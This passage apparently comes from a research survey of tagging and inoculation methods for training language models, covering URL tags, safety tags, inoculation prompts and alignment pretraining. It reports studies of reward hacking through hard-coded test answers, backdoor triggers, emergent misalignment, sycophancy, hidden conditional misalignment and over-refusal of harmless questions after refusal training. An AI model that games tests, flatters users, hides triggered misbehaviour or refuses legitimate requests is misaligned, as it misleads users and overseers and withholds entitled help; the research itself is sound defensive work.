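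The models were tested without tags on ten benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, with five worked examples in each prompt. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7. A standard model averaged 55.7 with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The gains were smaller at other sizes, with 0.2 points at 600 million parameters and 0.6 points at both 3 billion and 8 billion.

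Each result comes from a single run. When the researchers repeated the last tenth of the standard run with three different sets of data, the average varied by only about 0.1. This probably understates the variation between complete runs, since all three repeats shared the first nine tenths of training.

They also varied how the 1.6-billion-parameter model saw untagged text:

| Training data | Average of ten tests | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
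|---|---|---|---|
| All untagged | 55.7 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| All tagged | 50.3 | 37.2 | 28.8 |
| 90% tagged and 10% untagged, mixed throughout | 56.4 | 63.7 | 43.1 |
| 90% tagged, then 10% untagged | 56.7 | 63.8 | 44.1 |
| 80% tagged, then 20% untagged | 56.8 | 64.2 | 46.0 |
| 70% tagged, then 30% untagged | 56.2 | 60.9 | 45.0 |

The second row shows how a model like CTRL performs when the user leaves out the tag. The two tests in the table account for about three quarters of the net loss. Scores on most of the others fell by only a few points, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by almost six. Most, but not all, of what the model learned from tagged text was still available without a tag.

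Leaving the tags off a tenth of the data was enough to repair this. Saving the untagged documents for the end of training worked slightly better than mixing them in, though a difference of 0.3 points between single runs is weak evidence. The untagged stage also didn't erase the effect of the tags. When the researchers put an invented but fitting address such as www.factquizmaster.com before the questions, the average rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The same addresses made almost no difference to the standard model.

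Tags can also lower performance. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7 on CommonsenseQA without a tag, 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9 with the address of a trivia site. With the tag en.wikipedia.org, the model's text was several times less toxic than that of a standard model without a tag.

The gain in training hardly depends on what an address means. Replacing each address with a random string gave the same average of 56.7, while using only the ending, such as "org", gave 56.2. Gao and colleagues conclude that the tags help by showing the model which documents belong together. They suggest the model may learn to prioritise useful groups or may form a better organised representation of the data, but they don't know which.

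The untagged documents in the final stage came from the same dataset as the tagged ones, so the model's default output still resembled the whole dataset. If a developer used a hand-picked set for this stage instead, the default output should move closer to that set.

### Should the model also learn to predict the tag?

Gao and colleagues calculated the loss only on the documents, because training the model to predict the tags as well made the results slightly worse. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose developers put a readable line before each training example, stating the example's type, language, domain and source. The model learned to predict this line along with the text for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, and after that received the line only as input.

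A model that has learned to predict the tags has also learned how common each kind of document is in its training data. Without a prompt, it can generate a tag and then a text to match, similar to the substitute for a null label suggested earlier for image generators.

### Does the untagged final stage always help?

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tried to reproduce the gains with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In their own method, they put two marker tokens before every text, with the tag between them, but left out the tag in 10% of cases, spread evenly over training. The empty pair works like the null label in an image generator, and they used it to test the models. Every intermediate version of the model can therefore work without a tag, which is not the case when untagged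 text is kept for a final stage.

The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks.

| Tag in training | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Educational quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address, then an untagged final stage | 46.2 | 46.7 |

With five examples in the prompt, the model trained on web addresses matched the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens, but the recipe with an untagged final stage brought no gain. Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in data, model and test software may explain this. Both studies found that addresses can help, but their results differ on whether untagged text works better at the end of training or mixed in with tagged text.

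Supplying a suitable tag at test time raised the five-shot scores to 48.3 for URL tags, 47.5 for topic and format tags, and 47.0 for quality tags. Fan and colleagues found that topic and format tags did not speed up training but were effective for controlling what the model wrote, including with guidance at w = 0.5. A tag can therefore give the user control even if it does not improve the model's untagged performance.

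### Short prompts

The gain from web addresses appeared only with the longer prompts. This fits the artificial-grammar experiment described earlier, in which Higuchi and colleagues found that models trained with detailed labels could not infer them from five-token prompts but could from longer ones. Giving the models the labels at test time greatly reduced the prediction loss. The researchers advise developers not to use labels more detailed than a model could infer from a typical prompt.

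The harm was much milder on real text. The model trained on addresses scored about as well as the standard one when the prompt contained no examples, and the worst loss in the table is 0.9 points. One reason may be that even a bare benchmark question gives far more clues about what kind of text it is than five symbols of an artificial grammar do. The effect might be larger for a user who types only two or three words, but these benchmarks don't test that.

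The advice to avoid very detailed labels also needs qualification. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, repeated the experiment with finer tags. A quality score with three levels did not help, but with the same score in steps of a tenth, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained the standard way on 100 billion. Open-ended descriptions of topic and format also helped, while a fixed list of 576 combinations did not. The tests used prompts with several examples, which give a model plenty of text to infer the label from. For short prompts, the evidence still favours coarse tags.

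*Beyond URLs* also tried putting the tag after the document and training the model to predict it. The model then always reads the document without a tag, so it doesn't need separate untagged training to work without one. Predicting the tag also trains the inference that Higuchi and colleagues found lacking. Detailed topic and format tags at the end raised the average from 46.7 to 47.3, the same average as with tags at the front. But a user can't request a kind of text with a tag that comes after it.

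Some of the benefit may have little to do with the tag's content. Placing five uninformative tokens before every document raised the average to 47.1. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens came to reflect the quality of the text, so the model had partly made up for the missing label.

### Tagging only the harmful text

The methods described so far leave a random sample untagged. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) instead inserts a tag only in text that classifiers flagged as potentially unsafe. The rest has no tag, so by default the model imitates text the classifiers considered safe, including any harmful text they missed.

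The program inserts the tag at a random 5% of the positions in an unsafe passage, rather than at the front. This rate worked better than 3% or 10%. As a result, the model learns to predict the tag wherever the text so far looks unsafe. A model that learned the training distribution exactly would assign the tag a next-token probability of about 5% of the probability that the passage is unsafe.

The researchers use this as a detector during generation:

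1. The program considers several possible continuations of the text.
2. For each one, it reads off the probability that the next token would be the tag.
3. It discards the half with the highest probabilities.
4. It keeps the likeliest of the rest and repeats the process.

The program thus never asks for safe text with a tag. It avoids text that the model itself would tag as unsafe.

The tags were part of a larger recipe for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. To test how well the effects lasted, the researchers trained each version to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless arithmetic problems, which is known to weaken such training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards.

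| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |
| Complete recipe, with tags | 8.4% |

The tags, and the detector that depends on them, may explain much of the final drop from 20.0% to 8.4%. The timing of the tags also seemed to matter. For a model with standard pretraining and tags added only during instruction training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the arithmetic. But that model probably also lacked the rewritten text and the refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tagging early.

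### Keeping the tags out of the text

A tag at the front of a text competes with the rest of the text for influence over the model's output. An attacker who controls the prompt can fill it with evidence for a different label, such as the lists of email addresses. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the labels a separate input. One network processes the labels, and a second generates the text using the first network's representations. Information flows only from the first network to the second, so a prompt cannot change how the model represents the labels.

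Their labels are also much more detailed than "good" and "bad". They started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which stand for a recognisable topic or style. They then merged similar features to get 844 labels. Each stretch of training text comes with a list of some features that are present and some that are absent, with the rest left unspecified. The model therefore trains with partly missing labels throughout.

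They also spliced together pieces of different documents. In ordinary text, the preceding sentences already contain most of the information a label would provide, so a model can largely ignore the label. After a splice, the earlier text is a poor predictor of what follows, so the label becomes useful.

The resulting model has 3 billion parameters. The researchers set it to write about a given concept and let an automatic attacker add text to the prompt to suppress that concept. The model kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a more capable model that received the concept as an ordinary instruction, kept 26%. A model fine-tuned on the same kind of steered conversations kept 85%. When the attacker could optimise the prompt's numerical representation directly, the fine-tuned model kept at most 42%, while the new model kept at least 81%.

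Attacks on the model's internal activations weakened the labels about as much as they weakened other methods. The new model also scored slightly lower on most benchmarks than a comparable standard model, which the researchers attribute to repeating the training data almost ten times. They repeated it because labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computation as the pretraining.

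When the user gives no label, the model predicts which features the next stretch of text will have, then writes text to match. This resembles the image generators that first generate a representation and then an image to match it. But the prediction depends on the preceding text, so a prompt can still influence the default. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, although they expect that doing so would require access to the model's internals.

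### The argument over keeping a bad mode

Korbak and colleagues present tagging as a way to learn from bad text without imitating it. Filtering also prevents this imitation, but it discards whatever else the text contains, such as facts, vocabulary and working code. Their results support this, since filtering reduced general ability more than tagging did on two of the three tasks. They add that scoring the text takes little compute compared with pretraining, because a small classifier is enough.

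A model may also need exposure to bad text to recognise it. Maini and colleagues found that training on only the safest text made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, which they attributed to its lack of exposure to unsafe patterns. But the model may not need the original text, because adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text brought the compliance rate below that of a model trained on unfiltered data. A model trained on the rewritten versions is also trained much less to produce the harmful originals.

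The main objection to tagging is that the model still learns to produce the bad text, and the bad tag easily elicits it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block the tag and remove it from users' messages, but anyone who downloads the weights can put it back. Even with the tag blocked, Korbak and colleagues' models produced more and more bad output in response to adversarial prompts.

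How serious this is depends on the alternative to tagging. A model trained on the same data without tags can write everything the tagged model can, and a few toxic sentences in the prompt are often enough to make it produce more. Tagging makes the bad mode easier to request but also easier to avoid, since a program can block the tag, monitor its probability or steer away from it. A developer therefore loses little by tagging instead of using standard training, but keeps a risk that successful filtering would have removed.

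Whether to tag or filter bad text also depends on what makes it bad. Insults and untidy code are mostly a matter of style, and a malicious user could teach them to a model trained without them with a little fine-tuning, so removing them from pretraining gives little protection. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful because of the information in them. If a model has learned that information from tagged documents, the tag may make the model less likely to produce it by default, but someone with the weights could still extract it. Castillo and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered such dual-use knowledge out of pretraining data and made it harder to restore by fine-tuning. A developer can filter out dangerous knowledge and tag text that is merely unpleasant or badly written.

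## Tagging bad examples so that the untagged default stays good

Maini and colleagues tagged only the unsafe text in pretraining, so that the model would stay safe by default when no tag was present. Since late 2025, several groups have applied this idea to later stages of training, often with an ordinary sentence as the tag.

As in pretraining, deleting the bad examples would discard anything useful they teach. Developers may also know what is wrong with a dataset but be unable to find every example with the fault.

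### Inoculation prompting

An inoculation prompt is an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Developers use it as follows:

1. Identify an unwanted behaviour in the fine-tuning data, such as answering in Spanish.
2. Write an instruction that asks for it, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
3. Add the instruction to the prompts of the examples that show the behaviour, and leave the responses as they are.
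4. Fine-tune the model as usual.
5. Deploy it without the instruction.

Two groups developed the method independently and published it in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions, half answered in Spanish and half in French. On general questions from another dataset, the model then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added an instruction to answer in Spanish to only the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French. Tagging only the French half made it answer in Spanish. An exact learner would do the same, because its untagged examples would all be in the language that wasn't tagged.

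In another experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and every example included an instruction to answer in Spanish. When tested without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in English, often in capitals. When the training instruction was to use capitals instead, the model tested without it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

The model presumably answered in English because it had done so before fine-tuning, as the fine-tuning data contained no untagged examples that could have taught it to. Tagging every example in fine-tuning can therefore preserve a default that the model already has. CTRL had no earlier default to preserve, because its developers tagged all its text from the start.

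The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, where the Spanish instruction also made the model learn the capitals less well. Tan and colleagues could not explain why, and the effect did not occur in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

### Learning to code from programs that cheat

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) took the method's name from Tan and applied the method to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly. They trained Qwen2-7B, a model that had only been pretrained, to write short Python functions. Each prompt described a problem and gave one test case. Every training solution passed that test by hard-coding the answer, so it would fail on other inputs.

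A solution counted as correct if it passed the visible test and two hidden ones, and as a hack if it passed only the visible one. One of the inoculation prompts was an instruction to write code that worked on the provided test and failed on everything else. The results are averages over five training runs.

Models trained with inoculation prompts wrote more correct solutions and fewer hacks than a model trained on the same data without them. When every training solution was a hack, models trained with two of the four prompts still wrote more correct solutions than the original model. Wichers and colleagues think these models learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacks. When half of the training solutions were correct, models trained with any of the four prompts wrote more correct solutions than the original model.

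Training on the hacks without a special prompt and then asking for a general solution at deployment worked less well than training with any of the inoculation prompts. Unrelated training instructions, such as one not to write C#, also did much worse than the inoculation prompts, so it was not enough for the training and deployment prompts to differ.

### Preventing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model harmful in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect with insecure code, reward hacking, and a seemingly harmless set of unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

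Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases. Without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, such as writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt described malice, not bad code. A developer who wants secure code as well would probably need a different prompt or better data.

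Another experiment tested the method against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. The training data contained 6,000 examples of insecure code with a special token in the user's message and 6,000 of secure code without it. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that was misaligned whenever the token appeared. When the training data also included a prompt describing the assistant as evil only if the message contains an unusual token, the trigger had little effect at deployment. A prompt that called the assistant evil without mentioning a trigger worked much less well. The developer therefore doesn't need to know the trigger or which examples contain it, but does need to suspect that there is one.

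### Why asking for a behaviour can keep a model from learning it

Both groups propose that this happens because training changes a model only as far as its predictions differ from the examples. If the prompt already makes the model answer in Spanish, the model learns little from the Spanish in the examples. The capital letters are still unexpected, so it learns those. Wichers and colleagues describe this on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog as removing the pressure on the model to internalise the unwanted behaviour.

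Suppose a model behaves badly 1% of the time, and fine-tuning continues until it does so 99% of the time on the training prompts. The odds of bad behaviour rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. If an inoculation prompt already raises the rate to 90%, the odds start at 9:1, and training has to multiply them only by 11. If training multiplies the odds by the same factor with or without the prompt, the odds without it would rise from 1:99 to 11:99, a rate of 10% rather than 99%.

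| Bad behaviour with the prompt, before training | Factor by which training raises the odds | Bad behaviour without the prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the prompt has no effect) | 9,801 | 99% |
| 50% | 99 | 50% |
| 90% | 11 | 10% |
| 99% | 1 | 1% |

On this account, the prompts that best elicit a behaviour before training should also best prevent the model from learning it. Wichers and colleagues tested this by comparing how often the original model misbehaved under each candidate prompt with how well that prompt prevented the behaviour from being learned in training. The correlation was 0.57 for both test hacking in the Mixtral model and agreeing with users' mistakes, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a task about restaurant reviews.

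In the restaurant task, the model had to predict a reviewer's rating. All the training reviews that mentioned ambiance had high ratings and all the others had low ones, while the test data had the opposite pattern. A prompt stating the false rule about ambiance restored most of the accuracy the model had lost by learning that rule. A prompt that named the wrong feature, such as food, did much worse.

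Tan and colleagues also found that the prompt's meaning matters. A prompt that described subtle errors in the assistant's code prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code, but a similarly worded prompt that did not mention errors failed to prevent it. Small differences in wording could matter too, as prompts that mentioned "malice" worked better than ones that mentioned only being "evil".

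They then gave meaningless prompts a meaning by teaching Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". Next, they trained the model on Spanish answers in capitals, with one of these prompts. "You are Bob" was about as effective as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish at reducing how much the model learned to answer in Spanish. "You are Alice" was less effective at reducing how much it learned to use capitals, so a learned association does not always work as well as a plain instruction.

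The coding experiment with Qwen2-7B fits the explanation less well. The prompts worked in training even though none of them made the original model cheat, presumably because it had not yet learned to follow instructions. The model may have learned to follow the prompts early in fine-tuning. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* proposes another possibility, conditionalisation, in which the model associates a behaviour with whatever prompt was present in training, even an arbitrary one.

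Conditionalisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because unrelated prompts did much worse in the same experiment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports that some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the model had only tied its misalignment to the prompt, the prompt should have brought all of it back.

### Sycophancy and other limits

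Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on conversations in which users always proposed correct answers to problems about greatest common divisors, and the model praised them and worked through the solution. This taught it to agree with wrong answers too. Most prompts that told the model the user was correct reduced this agreement but slightly lowered its accuracy on these problems. The results also depended on small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

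A later study, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, looked at what the model did instead of agreeing. It used a reconstructed version of the same task and tried 16 prompts in each of two positions, with four training runs per setting. Prompts placed after the user's message reduced agreement most, by 20.9 percentage points on average and up to 55.3. But in every setting, the model rejected the user's answer and gave the right one in less than 0.6% of responses. More often it refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's wrong result.

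One likely reason is that an inoculation prompt can keep a model from learning to agree with users but can't teach it to correct them. The replacement behaviour has to come from earlier training or from other examples. In the language experiment, the model could go back to English. A small model that was never good at correcting users has no such behaviour to return to. Developers should therefore measure the behaviour they want, because the unwanted behaviour can decline without the wanted one replacing it.

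Inoculation also requires developers to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, because they have to describe it. Wichers and colleagues saw signs in two of their tasks that it becomes less effective with longer training, perhaps because the model's original understanding of the prompt fades. It also made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that even some harmless-looking system prompts can bring misalignment back.

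A developer may have to tag a whole dataset in which only some examples are bad, so the prompt's effect on the good examples matters. Using the prompt on data without the unwanted behaviour did not significantly reduce task performance, but it made one model worse at following instructions in general.

Both original studies used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples. But much of the interest in the method is in using it for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and learns from the reward it gets. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, says that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large-scale reinforcement learning and is likely to become harder to eliminate as models improve. It recommends that AI companies look for exploitable tasks, monitor training, and use techniques such as inoculation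 prompting to limit the harm from the hacking that still occurs.

### Teaching an answer and a refusal to the same question

Inoculation prompting often relies on the default behaviour the model had before fine-tuning. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) instead train the default directly. Their method, Token Inoculation, is for subjects in which hazardous and legitimate knowledge overlap. A model trained only to refuse hazardous questions also tends to refuse harmless ones from neighbouring subjects.

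The method uses a new special token and has two stages:

1. Continued pretraining. A program scores each sentence in a set of specialist documents by how hazardous it seems, and puts the token before those above a threshold. In the main experiment this was 40.5% of the sentences. The model trains on these documents together with ordinary encyclopedia text.
2. Fine-tuning. The model trains on 2,000 hazardous questions with the token directly before the answer. It also trains on 500 of the same questions without the token, each followed by a refusal, and on about 7,000 ordinary examples.

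Neither stage trains the model to write the token. The provider deploys the model without the token, and in that setting the model has learned to answer hazardous questions only with refusals.

Lee and colleagues compared the method with refusal training, which used the same refusals and ordinary examples but not the tagged answers. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that changes a model's weights to remove knowledge. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B. The general knowledge score is an average over several subjects, including some close to the hazardous material.

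| Model | Hazardous test (lower is better) | General knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Refusal training suppressed the hazardous answers most, but it also lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 32 points, compared with 5.5 for Token Inoculation. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%, but a model can score lower because refusals count as wrong answers.

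The results were less favourable on some other models. After Token Inoculation, accuracy on the hazardous test ranged from 17.4% to 30.2% across the five models Lee and colleagues tested. The highest value was for Llama 3.1-8B, whose general knowledge score also fell from 71.9% to 56.2%. Token Inoculation still scored best on every model on their combined measure, which is higher when a model is less accurate on the hazardous test and more accurate in a neighbouring subject.

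When the questions had no answer options, the model refused 87.9% of the hazardous ones. It also refused 30.1% of the harmless questions from the neighbouring subject. The refusal-trained model refused 48.2% of these, and the original model refused none. The tagged answers made refusals more selective than refusal training did, but still far from precise.

The RMU model rarely refused in this format. It usually gave a wrong answer, and at least one of three AI judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of its responses, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation, 3.5% for refusal training and 45.0% for the original model. A low test score alone therefore may not show whether a model refused or answered badly.

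Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more selectively if it has learned the answer it must not give. They tested this by varying the share of tagged questions with correct answers from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge with the token were also better at telling hazardous questions from harmless ones without it, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Using the token in continued pretraining as well as fine-tuning, rather than in fine-tuning alone, raised the method's score on the combined measure from 0.70 to 0.83, where 1 is best.

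A user might try to recover the answers by typing the token. In a separate test, the model refused 86.3% of the hazardous questions without the token and 88.8% with the token in the question. One reason typing the token didn't work may be that training always put it directly before the answer, where a user of an online service cannot write. Someone who has the weights can put it there, so Lee and colleagues limit their claims to models that run on the provider's own servers.

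### Giving the tag a meaning in advance

An ordinary instruction has meanings that a developer doesn't control. A new token starts with no meaning, so it can't prevent any learning until the developer gives it one. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) give new tokens meaning during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training.

The researchers generated documents about AI systems that behave badly in a "quarantine" mode and well everywhere else. A new token marked this mode, which the documents described as a way for researchers to study unsafe behaviour. The team trained a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family on 300 million tokens each of these documents and the model's original pretraining data. They then taught it the chat format with 200,000 ordinary conversations.

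Finally, they fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous advice about money, health or extreme sports. The system prompt placed these conversations in quarantine mode. In some versions, the answers were also in German, all capitals, verse or Shakespearean English, to test whether a harmless feature of the same data would still carry over.

Without the token at test time, the model gave bad advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had the same system prompts but no special midtraining. Its average misalignment on six broader tests was 0.17, compared with 0.41. The writing styles carried over to some extent, so the model still used some of what it learned in quarantine mode.

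Ordinary inoculation prompting, however, did better on bad advice, did about as well on the broader tests, and preserved two of the four styles better. It also needs no midtraining. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their method is not a replacement for ordinary inoculation prompting.

The method also depends heavily on its settings:

- Model size. With a 30-billion-parameter model it was ineffective. With a 550-billion-parameter model it reduced broad misalignment but hardly changed the rate of bad advice. The researchers had tuned the settings for the 120-billion-parameter model.
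- Amount of text. In a separate series of runs, 10 million tokens of the special documents had little effect. With 300 million, the rates were 0.26 for bad advice and 0.19 for broad misalignment, but with 1.8 billion they rose to 0.38 and 0.26. One possible reason is that the many examples of bad behaviour had more effect than the condition attached to them.
- Subject of the text. Documents in which the token only made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing, still lowered bad advice by about 9 points on average and broad misalignment by about 13. More than half of the improvement in broad misalignment may therefore have little to do with the meaning of the token.

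The researchers also rewarded the model for dangerous advice in reinforcement learning. Without any tag, misalignment rose almost to the maximum, both on advice and on the broader tests. Midtraining on a mixture of unsafe behaviours kept it low in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting worked better. Neither method was consistently better, and results varied a good deal from run to run.

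### Changing the untagged text about AI

A developer can also leave the bad examples untagged and add good ones. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A language model told that it is an AI assistant may draw on this text to predict what such an assistant would do.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They wrote 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a difficult situation and offered a good and a bad action. For about two thirds of the questions, they also generated training documents about AI systems in similar situations. These documents made up about 1% of the data. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

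| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text, plus 1% about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text, plus 1% about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, even on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. Choosing at random would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text only slightly preferred the good action, whereas a score of 9% indicates a clear preference.

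In the untagged mixture described earlier, so little text may have had such a large effect because a model given a prompt about an AI facing a difficult choice relies mostly on the training documents that resemble the prompt. Documents that are 1% of the whole collection can be a large share of those.

The effect lasted through post-training on conversations and preferences, which included safety examples. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model given good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The added documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most four points. Adding them only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

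The method had less effect in a test closer to how companies train their products. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used 340 million tokens of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on documents about well-behaved AI, another on documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had the same reasoning training, using reinforcement learning and no safety examples.

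On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. On tests of chat behaviour, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy without extra documents. On tasks that required the model to act, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

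OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the subject of alignment more prominent, which could help the model learn good behaviour later. Adding the documents late probably doesn't explain the weak results by itself, since Tice and colleagues still got most of the benefit when they added documents late. More likely reasons are the reinforcement learning and the larger difference between the documents and the tests. The 9% result is therefore good evidence of how the model chooses in written scenarios, but weak evidence of how a deployed agent will act.

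Tagging and added text can work together because they apply at different stages. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested the combination on two 6.9-billion-parameter models with alignment pretraining and one with ordinary pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad examples without an inoculation prompt produced emergent misalignment in 6.6% to 7.3% of answers, depending on the model. With a strong inoculation prompt, the rate fell to 0.2% to 0.3%. Since the rates without a prompt were similar across the models, almost all the protection in this test seems to have come from the tag rather than from alignment pretraining.

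## How tagged behaviour leaks, and what clean untagged examples do

When developers attach the same inoculation prompt to every fine-tuning example, the data contain no examples of how the model should behave without it. The model may then lose useful behaviour along with the bad, or keep behaving badly without being prompted to.

### Losing the wanted behaviour as well

Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke study the first problem in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Conditionalisation, in which a model ties what it learned to the prompt it was trained with, can affect everything the model learns from the data.

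They repeated seven experiments from the two original studies to find out how much conditionalisation contributes to inoculation. Each experiment had a wanted trait, such as answering in French, and an unwanted one, such as being playful. In the three experiments on emergent misalignment, the "wanted" trait was the narrow behaviour in the data, such as giving bad medical advice, and the unwanted one was harmful behaviour on other subjects. They tried fixed inoculation prompts, irrelevant fixed prompts, such as a fact about Venus, and large sets of rewordings of the inoculation prompt. The table gives their own ratings of the evidence.

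| Experiment | Fixed inoculation prompt weakened both traits | Irrelevant prompts weakened some traits | Rewording restored some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | Strong | No | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Insecure code | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
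| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |
| Code that cheats on tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

With French as the wanted trait and capitals as the unwanted one, a single fixed prompt removed almost all the French. Rewording the prompt in many ways brought the French back and kept the capitals away. This fits conditionalisation, because a model can't tie its new habits to one exact sentence if the sentence keeps changing. But rewording usually brought back the unwanted trait too, and in the experiments on insecure code and reward hacking, it removed most or all of the protection against emergent misalignment.

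The irrelevant prompts had less consistent effects. One significantly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, but in the experiment with Spanish and capitals, they made both traits carry over more. Even training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another lowered the measured misalignment. A study of inoculation that lacks an irrelevant-prompt control may therefore overstate how much the instruction's meaning contributes.

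Also, if a prompt asks for exactly what the training answers do, the model has almost nothing left to learn, and the developer could have got the same result without training.

Riché and Warncke used small models and one training run per setting, and they could not determine how much of the published results is due to conditionalisation. They still think that inoculation, when it works well, mostly affects the unwanted trait. In two further experiments, the wanted trait was citing sources, and the inoculation prompt did not weaken it.

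### Defaults that look clean

Bad behaviour can also become tied to a cue that nobody added as a tag. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. In one version, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish, so fish worked as a label for the bad examples.

The researchers then asked the model general questions, each in an ordinary version and a sea-related one. For the three questions they highlight, no answers to the ordinary versions were misaligned. On the sea-related versions, the misalignment rates were 8.7% for a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% for a question about making money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% for one about guests at a seafood dinner. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on a truthfulness test, so ordinary checks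 would not have revealed the problem.

Another experiment trained models on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat. Without a cue in the prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the system prompt gave a cue by asking for answers in a code-like format, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rate stayed below 2.1% without the cue. With it, the rate was 31.2% for the 20% mix and 43.3% for the 90% mix.

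The formula for filling in a missing label helps explain why the proportions mattered so little. An ordinary question looks like the chat data and nothing like the programming tasks, so it points to harmless chat even when chat is rare. A code-like format points just as strongly to the programming tasks. Adding harmless chat therefore does little for prompts that resemble the bad examples, and the clean data would have to include such prompts too.

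Training on the insecure code first and harmless chat afterwards worked better. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's rate with the code-like prompt was 0.41%, which is very low but about ten times its rate without the prompt.

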